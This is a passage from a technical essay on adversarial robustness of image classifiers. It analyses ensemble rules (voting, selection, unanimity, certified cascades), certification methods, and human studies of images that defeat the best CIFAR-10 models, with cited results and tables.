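$$\text{for every } \delta\in\Delta \text{ there is a model } j \text{ such that } f_j(x+\delta)=y .$$

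The second condition is easier to meet. Two models may each be fooled by some altered version of an image even though no single version fools both. A perfect selector would then always have a correct model to choose, so it would succeed on an image in the all-fail set. The union rate therefore isn't a strict ceiling for a combined system either. But real selectors don't know the right label, and most fall well short of the union rate.

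Any rule that returns the common answer when all the models agree is robustly correct on at least the all-robust set, whatever the attacker does. For the 17 models in the 2021 count, this minimum is 33.2%, while the best single model reaches 63.92% and the union rate is 75.3%. A bad rule could therefore lose about half of the robustness that the best model has alone.

### Majority voting

Suppose three models vote on three pictures. In one pool of models, each model fails on a different picture, while in another, each succeeds on a different picture.

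| Picture | First pool: robustly correct | Vote guaranteed? | Second pool: robustly correct | Vote guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | Yes | A | No |
| 2 | A and C | Yes | B | No |
| 3 | A and B | Yes | C | No |

Both pools have a union rate of 100%. In the first, two models always give the right label and outvote the third. In the second, two models can be fooled on every picture, and the vote goes wrong if one altered picture gives both of them the same wrong label. Such a picture may not exist, in which case the vote is still correct, but testing each model separately can't establish that. Transfer matters more for a vote than for the union rate, because the attacker has to fool two models with one picture.

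Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, describe three imaginary models that are each robust on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two models are robust on each of 75 images, the majority vote is robust on those 75. No arrangement can guarantee more, because each image needs two of the 150 successes. If instead all three models are robust on 25 images and only one is robust on each of the other 75, the union rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the vote's guaranteed score drops from 75% to 25%.

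Real defences tend to find the same images hard, which limits the gain from combining them. In an earlier example, a quarter of the images defeat 90% of the models that a method can produce and the rest defeat 10%. One such model is robust on 70% of images, and three have a union rate of 81.7%, but two or more of the three are robust on only 73.6%. A vote is therefore guaranteed less than a third of the successes that the union adds to a single model's. In the other example, a fifth of the images defeat every model and the rest defeat one in eight, so one model is again robust on 70%. Three models have a union rate of 79.8%, and a vote is guaranteed to succeed on 76.6%, which is about two-thirds of the added successes. When models disagree on an image, voting helps if most of them succeed and hurts if most fail.

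Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, tried this with real CIFAR-10 defences. They began by adding up the models' class scores, as most earlier ensembles had done. Three TRADES models combined this way reached 56.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 54.08% for one. Adding the scores of a TRADES model, a MART model and a PGD-trained model gave only 51.9%, worse than TRADES or MART alone. They then tested each model separately on all the test images as altered in the attack on the summed scores, whether or not the attack had succeeded. TRADES was right on 65.5% of them and MART on 66.8%, but the PGD-trained model on only 48.8%. Its large scores for the wrong class outweighed the other two models' scores. Voting limits this effect because each model's vote counts equally, however large its scores are.

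| Voting models | Members' own scores | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES three times | 54.08% each | 54.90% |
| TRADES twice, PGD | 54.08% each, 46.94% | 56.03% |
| TRADES, MART, PGD | 54.08%, 54.86%, 46.94% | 57.32% |
| TRADES+SAT, PGD+HE, PGD | 54.65%, 54.59%, 46.94% | 59.20% |
| TRADES-AWP, PGD+HE, PGD | 57.60%, 54.59%, 46.94% | 59.84% |

*Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, adapted to the vote where there is one. SAT, HE and AWP are refinements of adversarial training.*

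Replacing one of three TRADES models with a PGD-trained model that is seven points weaker made the vote stronger. Devvrit and colleagues attacked all 35 possible trios from a pool of seven defences, so the best result, 59.84%, may be slightly inflated by chance. But the next four trios all scored above 59%, and the trio in the fourth row of the table beat each of its members by more than four points.

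The measured robustness of a vote depends heavily on the attack. A vote is a count, so it has no gradient to follow, and attackers had usually targeted the sum of the models' scores instead. Devvrit and colleagues considered only the models that still gave the right label at each step, and attacked the one that gave that label the lowest probability. They repeated this until the majority was wrong or the steps ran out. With AutoAttack as the underlying method, the vote of TRADES, MART and PGD kept 57.32% accuracy under this attack and 65.22% under the older one, so using only the older one would have overstated the vote's robustness by about eight points.

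Several details make the exact gains uncertain. The paper gives the budget as 8/255 in one place and 0.03 in another, which is about 4% smaller. It reports a score of 54.86% for MART under AutoAttack but 54.13% under the FAB attack alone, so the available attacks could have lowered at least one member's score further. Devvrit and colleagues also used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, after finding that the other two broke one more image in 1,000.

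They attribute the gain to the models' different training objectives. To test this, they attacked the two models in each pair separately and measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbations, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The average cosine was 0.485 for two TRADES models, 0.365 for TRADES and MART, and 0.20 for TRADES and PGD, but it was only 0.24 for two PGD-trained models. Perturbations against a PGD-trained model therefore differ almost as much from those against another PGD-trained model as from those against a TRADES model, so the different objective adds little to the difference.

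The votes among copies fit this reading. Under the paper's weaker attacks, three PGD-trained models gained about five points over one, and three TRADES models gained about three. Lee and Chung likewise found that plain PGD training left more images whose outcome depended on the random seed. (The gain for three TRADES models shrank to less than a point under the strongest attack, and the paper doesn't report that test for three PGD-trained models.)

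At the time, 59.84% was higher than any published CIFAR-10 result without extra training data. Single models have since far exceeded it, and the current RobustBench leader has 73.71%. So far, training one better model has improved results far more than combining three weaker ones, although the newer models could also be combined by voting.

### Trusting the most confident model

A vote discards correct answers that only a minority of the models give. *Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains models to specialise so that these answers can be used. Each network outputs the usual class probabilities and an estimate of how much probability it has put on the true class. Each perturbed picture counts most in training the network that already has the lowest error on it, so the others can concentrate on different pictures. A second round of training uses pictures perturbed to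 fool the whole system. At test time, the system uses the answer from the network with the highest estimate.

Cui and colleagues prove that picking the best network for each picture is at least as accurate as voting, because whenever a majority is right, at least one network is right. But the proof defines the best network as the one with the lowest error on the true label, which the system doesn't know when it classifies a picture. The system uses the confidence output instead, and they acknowledge that an attacker may be able to fool that too.

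A rule that follows the most confident model is weaker than a majority vote if an attacker can make a fooled model the most confident. The attacker then needs to fool only one model, whereas defeating a vote of three requires fooling two. In the worst case, where the attacker can do this with any model that is fragile on a given input, the system is robustly correct only on the all-robust set, the inputs on which every model is robust.

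Cui and colleagues tested for this with two adaptive attacks. One lowers the confidence of the most confident network, and the other searches for images on which confidence does not match correctness. They used small networks (ResNet-20) and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and trained every method separately for each budget.

| Method | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 67.7% | 40.8% | 25.8% |
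| DVERGE | 67.3% | 41.1% | 22.5% |
| MoRE | 67.9% | 37.8% | 24.0% |
| Synergy-of-Experts, ordinary PGD | 72.0% | 47.8% | 30.4% |
| Synergy-of-Experts, adaptive attack | 70.9% | 45.6% | 28.9% |

*Robust accuracy. A budget of 0.03 is slightly under 8/255. The first three rows are other ways of combining networks, tested with 50-step PGD.*

The adaptive attacks lower Synergy-of-Experts' score by only one or two points, and the defence stays about 4.5 points ahead of the best rival at 0.03. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the lead is probably real but not precisely known. The choice of attacks is a bigger reason for doubt, because the defence's inventors designed both adaptive attacks and the comparison doesn't use AutoAttack. Many of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also survived their inventors' own adaptive attacks.

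The main comparison also doesn't include a single network of the same total size, so it can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of having more parameters. The advantage almost disappears when the attacker can't see the system. Against three transferred perturbations per picture at 0.03, Synergy-of-Experts was right on 78.8% of pictures, MoRE on 78.4% and ADP on 78.3%.

### Choosing a model at random

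A system can avoid having a selector to fool by picking a model at random after the attacker has submitted the picture. If model j is chosen with probability p_j, the system's chance of a correct answer on the worst permitted picture is

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\sum_j p_j\,\mathbf 1\big[f_j(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Averaged over images, this can't fall below the weighted average of the models' robust accuracies, because one picture has to serve against all the models at once.

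Models A and B from the earlier example have robust accuracies of 70% and 68% on 1,000 images. If a coin flip decides which model answers, the answer is always right on the 620 images that both withstand. On the 140 contested images, the attacker fools the one vulnerable model, so the answer is right half the time, which adds 70 correct answers on average. On the 240 images that defeat both, the result depends on whether a single perturbation can fool both models. If one always can, these images add nothing and the expected total is 690; if none ever can, they add 120 and the total is 810. The coin flip beats model A alone only if more than 20 of the 240 images have no perturbation that fools both models.

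The main weakness is that an attacker can often try again. A picture that fools only B succeeds half the time, when the coin picks B. The chance that ten attempts all fail is less than one in 1,000. If one wrong answer is enough for the attacker, the system is then dependable only on the 620 images in the all-robust set, and either A or B alone would be better. Making the coin depend on the picture ensures that repeated attempts give the same result, but it turns the coin back into a selector, and an attacker who knows the system can predict its choices.

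Tests can also make random selection look more robust than it is. An attack that averages the two models' gradients may produce a perturbation that lies between the ones needed to fool each model and fools neither, although attacking just one model would have succeeded half the time.

### Answering only when all models agree

The union rate has a direct use if the system is allowed to refuse. Under the unanimity rule, the system gives a label only when every model agrees on it. An attacker who wants a wrong answer must then fool all the models with one picture, and a single robustly correct model prevents this. On every image counted in the union rate, the system will either give the right answer or refuse.

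An attacker can still force a refusal by fooling any one model. For A and B, the rule prevents a wrong answer on at least 760 of the 1,000 images but guarantees a right answer on only 620. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a refusal. Someone refused by a door lock can use a key instead, but a car that can't identify an obstacle must still brake, steer or keep going.

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, proved such guarantees for small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ensembles consist of specialists, and in the ten-model version each network learns to resist attacks on pictures of one particular digit. The specialist for threes has a certificate on 84.2% of threes, but on only 8.5% of all digits.

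| Models | Rule | Certified | Wrong without attack | Refused without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general model | – | 72.7% | 5.0% | – |
| Two, for similar-looking digits | Unanimity | 77.3% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Two, for similar-looking digits | Averaging | 78.1% | 3.0% | – |
| Five, for two digits each | Unanimity | 84.1% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| Five, for two digits each | Averaging | 85.3% | 1.7% | – |
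| Ten, for one digit each | Unanimity | 85.4% | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Ten, for one digit each | Averaging | 85.6% | 1.5% | – |

For the ten models when the vote must be unanimous, Jonas and Evans divide the 1,000 test images into 853 with a certificate, 48 that the models classify correctly but without a certificate, 97 refusals and one image that all ten models get wrong. These counts add up to 999, and the table's 85.4% suggests the first should be 854.

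The refusal rates are for unattacked pictures and could be far higher under attack. On a picture of a three, nine of the ten networks have had no training to resist an attack, and the attacker needs to change only one network's answer to make the system refuse. The unanimity certificate does not rule this out. Even the ten constant classifiers would meet Jonas and Evans's definition of unanimity-robustness on every picture, since they never agree on any label, including a wrong one.

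The averaging rows are more useful, because those systems always answer. Averaging the networks' final scores produces one larger network, which an existing method can certify as a whole. Proving that the average never scores a wrong label above the true one also rules out a unanimous mistake. If all the networks gave the same wrong label to some permitted picture, each would score that label above the true one, and so would their average.

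Majority voting did badly with the same specialists. Jonas and Evans certified each of five networks separately and found almost no images on which at least three were certified, because specialists for different digits are hardly ever certified on the same image. This lack of overlap suits a unanimity rule, but a certified majority vote needs most of the networks to be certified on the same image.

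Averaging can also be worth more than the separate certificates suggest. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, bound how far each network's lead for the true class can fall within the budget. For network t and one rival class, the guaranteed lead has the form c_t − ε‖L_t‖₁. Here c_t is a starting lead, ε is the maximum change per pixel, L_t lists how sensitive the bound is to each pixel, and the double bars add up the sizes of those sensitivities. For a weighted average of networks with weights α_t,

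$$\sum_t\alpha_t c_t-\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_t\alpha_t L_t\Big\|_1\;\ge\;\sum_t\alpha_t\big(c_t-\varepsilon\|L_t\|_1\big).$$

If brightening a pixel raises one network's lead and lowers another's, the two effects partly cancel in the average. RobBoost chooses the weights in that average to make the guaranteed leads as large as possible. With 12 certified MNIST models and a budget of 0.3, it lowered the share of images without a proof from 36% for a plain average to 34%. The improvement is small, and the networks were trained separately, without Jonas and Evans's division by digit.

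### Trying certified models in turn

Certificates seem to offer a selector that an attacker cannot fool. The system tries the models in a fixed order and returns the label from the first one that has a certificate for the image, reporting that model's certificate as its own. If no model has a certificate, the system returns the last model's label. Wong and colleagues built such cascades in 2018, and they appeared to certify many more images than any single model.

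Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certificate is true. For example, suppose pictures lie along a line, the attacker can move a picture by at most 1, and a picture of a frog is at 0.5. Model 1 labels every position below 1 "dog" and every position above 1 "frog". Model 2 labels every position near the picture "frog".

- At 0.5, Model 1 answers "dog", but its boundary is only 0.5 away, so it has no certificate. Model 2 has a certificate for "frog". The cascade answers "frog" and reports that no permitted change can alter this.
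- The attacker moves the picture to −0.5, which is within the budget. Model 1's boundary is now 1.5 away, so it has a certificate for "dog". The cascade never reaches Model 2 and answers "dog".

Both models' certificates remain valid. Model 1 answers "dog" everywhere within 1 of the new position, and Model 2 still answers "frog" throughout. But certification determines which model answers, and neither certificate covers that choice. The attacker changes which model answers by moving the picture further into the region where an earlier model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

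Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack. It looks for an earlier model that gives a different label, then searches for a permitted change that gives that model a certificate while removing the certificates of any models before it. It also tries to remove every earlier certificate and fool the last model, which answers even without one. They tested it on the cascades from 2018:

| Test | Best single model, proved | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, after attack |
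|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.58 | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per value | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 20.58% | 28.32% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

*Selected results from 15 cascades.*

The cascade in the first row certifies its answers as correct on 96% of images, but stays correct under attack on only 11%. The CIFAR-10 cascades do much better. The attack succeeded on between 2.7% and 17.7% of the images they certified, and their accuracy under attack was still higher than the best single model's certified accuracy.

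Mangal and colleagues conclude that cascades are almost always less robust than their best member, but their table shows this for only seven of the 15 cascades, all on MNIST. For CIFAR-10, the table compares an upper estimate of the cascade's robustness with a lower estimate of the single model's, which doesn't establish which is more robust. The attack found counterexamples for all 15 cascades, so the certificates they claim to provide are not valid guarantees.

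They also give a voting rule whose certificates are valid. The label with the most votes wins, and the result is certified if the winner's certified votes outnumber any rival's certified votes plus all uncertified votes. Certified votes can't change within the budget, but all the others could switch to the strongest rival. With three models, two certified votes for the same label are enough.

This valid rule did no better than the best single model in their experiments. The 2018 cascades trained each model only on images that earlier models couldn't certify, so their successes hardly overlapped. An equal vote among the models in the CIFAR-10 cascade at 2/255 (the fourth row of the table) certified just 18.07% of images. When Mangal and colleagues used an algorithm to set the voting weights, it usually gave more than 99% of the weight to one model, and the combination matched that model's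 score.

They then trained three models on all the data, changing only the random seed, and compared the methods again. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the smaller network, the best model had certificates for 46.43% of images. The cascade counted 55.49% as certified, and each of those images had a certificate for the right label from at least one model. Together, the three models therefore certified at least nine percentage points more images than the best one alone, but the valid vote certified only 43.48%, fewer than the best model. Across eight such tests, the equal vote never beat the best single model.

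### Several certificates for one model

Taking the best of several certificates is safe if they all concern the same model. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, do this for randomised smoothing, a method that classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and returns the most frequent label. How often the top label comes up determines how large a Euclidean change it can survive. In the most widely used version, due to Cohen and colleagues, the guaranteed distance is

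$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(E_0),$$

where σ is the amount of noise, E₀ is a cautious estimate of the top label's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5 and a share of 90%, the distance is 0.64.

This formula gives no guaranteed distance if the top label has less than half of the answers. Other formulas also use the runner-up's share, so they can still give a positive distance if the top label is clearly ahead. If one formula proves that the label can't change within 0.3 and another proves that it can't change within 0.5, the larger distance holds because both results are about the same classifier. An attacker has no selector to manipulate because there is no switching between models. The extra computation is small because every formula uses the same label counts.

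Cullen and colleagues compared three formulas for the guaranteed distance on ImageNet, including a new one of their own. At σ = 1, Cohen's formula gave the largest distance for 66% of pictures, theirs for 28%, and the third for 6%. Taking the largest distance for each picture raised the median only from 1.57, with Cohen's formula alone, to 1.59, but it raised the share of pictures with a distance above 0.05 from 89% to 98%. The median changed little because the new proofs are for pictures on which Cohen's formula gives little or no guaranteed distance.

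More noise makes the other formulas more useful, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. At σ = 0.25, where the classifier labels 64% of pictures correctly, taking the largest distance leaves the median at 0.77. At σ = 5, the median rises from 0 to 2.07, but only 9% of the labels are right. This kind of certificate guarantees that the label won't change, whether or not it is right. At σ = 1, the classifier is right on 43% of pictures, so no combination of certificates can prove it robustly correct on more than that.

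## What people see in the images that defeat the best model

Every score so far is based on the assumption that an image's correct label stays the same whatever the attacker does within the budget. But if a permitted change makes a horse look like a dog to people, a model that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though people would give the same answer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens to their own model, which leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

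### The leader's 2,629 failures

Bartoldson and colleagues showed the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which the best model fails to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images. Each judge chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people did the same for the original images.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. All others counted as invalid. Of the invalid images, 39% were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong label. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

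| Outcome under attack | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Leader correct | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Leader wrong, altered image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Leader wrong, altered image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Leader wrong, altered image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

The rule for validity is lenient, since an altered picture counts as valid if at least two of the four judges pick its original label. If a picture could be a horse or a dog and each judge picked one of the two at random, it would count as valid 69% of the time. GPT-4 gave the original label for only 44% of the images, but including it as a judge can only increase the number counted as valid.

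The people gave the original label for an average of 64% of the 2,629 altered images. To estimate a human score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 right, which gives 90.46%. They propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise the best model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%. Both scores were bound to rise, because the filter removes only images that the best model got wrong and that people mostly got wrong too.

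### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted a limit without using human judges. They trained networks of different sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, more than 200 combinations in all, and fitted a scaling law to the results. For training images of perfect quality, the law has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

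where L is a measure of error that includes error under attack, N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. The fit gives E = 0.48. A straight line fitted to the same networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L, converts this to 89.8%, very close to the human 90.46%.

The match is only approximate. A second formula puts E at 0.52, which corresponds to 86.8% accuracy on the line, and with images from one of the best existing generators the limit is only about 84%. The line can't hold everywhere, since it would give 126% accuracy at zero error, and no network has come close enough to 90% to show where the relationship stops being linear. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the experiments, since matching the human score would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with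 somewhat over 10²¹ for training the leading model.

Even an exact match wouldn't show that both limits have the same cause. The scaling law describes one family of networks trained in one way, so E may reflect weaknesses of that method as well as images that nobody could classify. Each limit could also involve a different tenth of the test set. To link them, researchers would need a much better network whose remaining failures are the images that people also get wrong.

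### Images on which agreeing with people means failing

Deceptive images set a limit of their own, which doesn't depend on the scaling law. Write h(x) for the class that people see in a picture. On a deceptive image, some permitted change δ makes people see a class other than the original label y, so

$$f(x+\delta)=h(x+\delta)\;\Rightarrow\; f(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

A classifier therefore cannot both agree with people about the altered picture and be robustly correct on the original image. This holds for every possible defence, including those that the attack never targeted.

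People see no clear class in ambiguous images, so a model that keeps the original label doesn't contradict them, and it may be using evidence that people miss.

The forced choice therefore applies to about 284 images, or 2.8% of the test set. If every model in a pool of any size classified these altered pictures as people do, all 284 would be in the all-fail set. But actual pools share far more failures than that. The 17 models in the 2021 count all failed on the same 2,471 images. Even if those included every deceptive image, the deceptive images would make up only 11% of them, and all 727 invalid images would make up 29%. People could still see the original class in most of the 1,902 valid images, so the leader's failures there look like shortcomings of the model.

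The true number of deceptive images could be higher, because the judges saw only the altered version of each image that defeated the leader. A different permitted change might deceive people about an image that counted as valid, or about one of the 7,371 that the leader got right. Attacks on other models might find such changes.

### Doubts about the judges and the pictures

The count depends on three people from the team that built the model, and only two of them had to agree with the network for an image to count as deceptive. The judges knew that the pictures had been altered and could see a running score, which may have helped them resist the attack. The attack was also designed to fool the network. One designed to fool people might have fooled the judges more often, so 90.46% is probably too high an estimate of human robustness.

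The attack didn't cause all of the judges' errors. Their accuracy on the altered pictures was 25% lower than on the originals. If that means percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, or about 300 images. The same calculation would give people a score of about 97% without an attack, so the attack would account for only six or seven points of the gap between 90.46% and 100%. The leader also mislabels 632 of these images without any attack. AutoAttack normally leaves such images unaltered, so about a quarter of the pictures counted as altered may have been identical to the originals.

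The human score would also depend on who judged the images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) collected three labels from online workers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Nobody had attacked these images, yet a single worker's label differed from the official one 17% to 18% of the time, and all three workers agreed on only 60% of the images.

No replication of Bartoldson and colleagues' human study appears to have been published, although they put some of the pictures online as a quiz. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023) reports the nearest comparison, a study with 60 hired outside judges. Their majority vote matched the intended class for 70% of the new CIFAR-10-style pictures that an image generator had created to fool a classifier. These pictures were not small alterations of test images, so the remaining 30% doesn't indicate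 how often people are deceived at 8/255.

Some informal support also comes from CIFAR-100. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), written in defence of "Ensemble everything everywhere", describes changes within 8/255 that made people see a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. These examples show that such changes are possible at the standard budget, but not how common they are.

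### Wrong labels in the test sets

Some images may count as deceptive only because their official label is wrong. The network and the judges will then probably give the same correct label, even if the attack did nothing. A classifier that gives the same label as people is still marked wrong on these images, but correcting the official label would fix this.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors by having an algorithm flag labels that were unlikely according to a trained classifier. Five online workers then checked each of the 275 flagged labels in the CIFAR-10 test set. For 54 images, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three of the five workers agreed with the official label. A majority agreed on the same alternative label for only 18 of those images. These are minimum counts, because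 nobody checked the labels that the algorithm didn't flag.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used an existing collection of about 50 human votes per image. The most common vote differed from the official label on 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 test set, or about 80 images. If the network and the judges agreed with the vote on all of these images, label errors would account for more than a quarter of the 284 deceptive images. The 18 images from Northcutt and colleagues would account for about 6%.

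Label errors can't explain much of the all-fail set under attack. Even if all 80 mislabelled images were among the 2,471 shared failures in the 2021 count, they would make up only 3% of the total. Label errors explain far more of the shared failures when there is no attack. Guo tested 66 ordinary classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet images that people had relabelled. All 66 failed on 1,892 of them, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole collection. Accurate classifiers rarely all fail on a correctly labelled image, so most of their few shared failures are label errors.

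ImageNet models under attack probably fall in between. The top model on the leaderboard fails on 37.88% of images. If 11.1% of RobustBench's test images are mislabelled too, label errors could account for at most 29% of its failures.

### Models that ignore changes people can see

A model can resist deceptive images by keeping its original label even when an image has changed so much that people would label it differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each test digit, an algorithm searched the dataset for a similar-looking picture of a different digit, shifting and rotating the candidates to improve the match. It then altered the test picture to resemble the best match as closely as the perturbation limit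 allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of pictures and the hand-made changes on 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%.

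Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to classify 87% of the MNIST test set correctly under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the official label on 96 of the 100 pictures that the algorithm had altered by up to 0.4, but its label matched people's on only 63. On the 50 hand-made pictures, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proofs were still valid, but they guaranteed the official label even where people saw something else.

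Defended networks agreed with people less often than an undefended one did. On the pictures altered by up to 0.3 in which people saw a new digit, the undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained to resist changes of that size never did. There were only about 20 such pictures, but when Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist changes of various sizes, those trained for larger changes agreed with people less often.

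They trace the problem to features that predict the label within a dataset but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect it. A network that relies on this clue can be very robust and still miss a change that turns one digit into another. Randomly rotating and shifting the training pictures reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

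Adversarial training may directly teach a network excessive invariance. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that, after an ordinary 10-step training attack, people might take for a dog. Training on the altered picture rewards the network for still answering "horse".

The MNIST budget of 0.4 is almost 13 times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so these rates don't carry over to CIFAR-10. For that dataset, Tramèr and colleagues could cite evidence only for larger budgets, such as an earlier finding that changes of 25/255 reliably fool people.

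A smaller budget can't fully solve the problem, because mathematical distance is a poor measure of what people notice. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet picture in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, next to the original with random noise of the same Euclidean length. People barely notice the noise. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) likewise found no consistent Euclidean length at which altered CIFAR-10 pictures became ambiguous. In one example, a change of length 1.12 was enough to make a ship look like a car at first glance. (A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 allows lengths of up to 1.74.)

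The union rate can therefore rise because a new model withstands changes that don't alter what people recognise in the image, or because it ignores changes that do. Evaluations that use standard attacks count both as successes for the model.

### How closely robust models follow people

Current robust models only partly agree with people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet models confidently give different labels. Sixty participants chose between those two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Each model matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures aimed at it, about what chance would give. Each participant's choice matched the majority answer of the others about 86% of the time, so the pictures weren't just too unclear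 to classify.

Those four models were at a disadvantage because the researchers had designed the pictures to exploit their disagreements. The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had no part in creating the pictures:

| Pair | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| A model and a person | 67.3% |
| Two models | 67.2% |

If both labels are equally common, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.63, 0.35 and 0.34. The models agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of classifying these pictures. Agreement on ordinary photographs may be higher, since the researchers kept only pictures on which two robust models disagreed.

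The generated pictures aren't small alterations of test images, so the results can't show which images in an all-fail set are deceptive. They do test whether more robust models agree more with people. Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no significant correlation with accuracy under PGD, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have been significant.

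## What mathematics says about failures no defence can avoid

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are so similar that an attacker can turn both into the same third picture without exceeding the budget. Any label a classifier gives the third picture will be wrong for at least one of the originals, so the classifier can't be robustly correct on both. This is true of every classifier that gives one fixed label per picture, however much data or computing power went into it.

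### The conflict graph

Two images of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn them into the same picture. Under both usual budgets, this happens exactly when the images are at most twice the budget apart, because the attacker can then move both to the midpoint. If we draw each image as a point and join every conflicting pair with a line, a classifier must fail on at least one end of every line.

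Conversely, for any set of images with no lines between them, some classifier is robustly correct on the whole set. It gives every picture that the attacker could make from one of these images that image's label. No picture gets two labels, because two images that required different labels for the same picture would have a line between them. The minimum number of failures is therefore the size of the smallest set of images that touches every line.

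For example, let a and b be cats and c, d and e be dogs, with conflicts a–c, a–d and b–e. The conflicts a–c and b–e have no image in common, so a classifier must fail on at least two images. Failing on just a and b, or just a and e, achieves this minimum, and no other pair does. A classifier that is robustly correct on a must fail on c, d and at least one of b and e.

| Classifier | a | b | c | d | e | Robust accuracy |
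|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | fails | fails | robust | robust | robust | 60% |
| Q | fails | robust | robust | robust | fails | 60% |
| R | robust | robust | fails | fails | fails | 40% |

P and Q are both optimal on these images but fail on different sets of them, with a kappa of only 0.17, so an unavoidable error rate doesn't determine which images a classifier gets wrong. Their all-fail set contains only a, which every optimal classifier gets wrong.

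R answers "cat" for every image. Adding it to the pool raises the union rate to 100%, as with the constant classifiers described earlier, even though no single classifier can exceed 60%. Conflicts limit how many images one classifier can get right, but they can't cause every possible classifier to fail on the same image.

*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) extends this approach to cross-entropy. The classifier now assigns a probability to each image's true class, and the probabilities for two conflicting images can't add up to more than 1. In the example, cross-entropy is lowest when a gets one third, c and d get two thirds each, and b and e get one half each. Minimising it favours the two dogs over a but doesn't favour b or e over the other, so which of those two a trained classifier favours could depend on something as arbitrary as the random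 seed.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest maximum-norm distance between images of different classes is 0.212 (54/255) for two training images and 0.220 (56/255) for a test image and a training image. At the usual budget of 8/255, two images conflict only if they are within 16/255 of each other, so none of these pairs do. The first conflict among the training images appears at a budget of about 27/255. The paper lists no distances between two test images, but there are only 1/25 as many test pairs as training pairs, so a much closer pair is unlikely.

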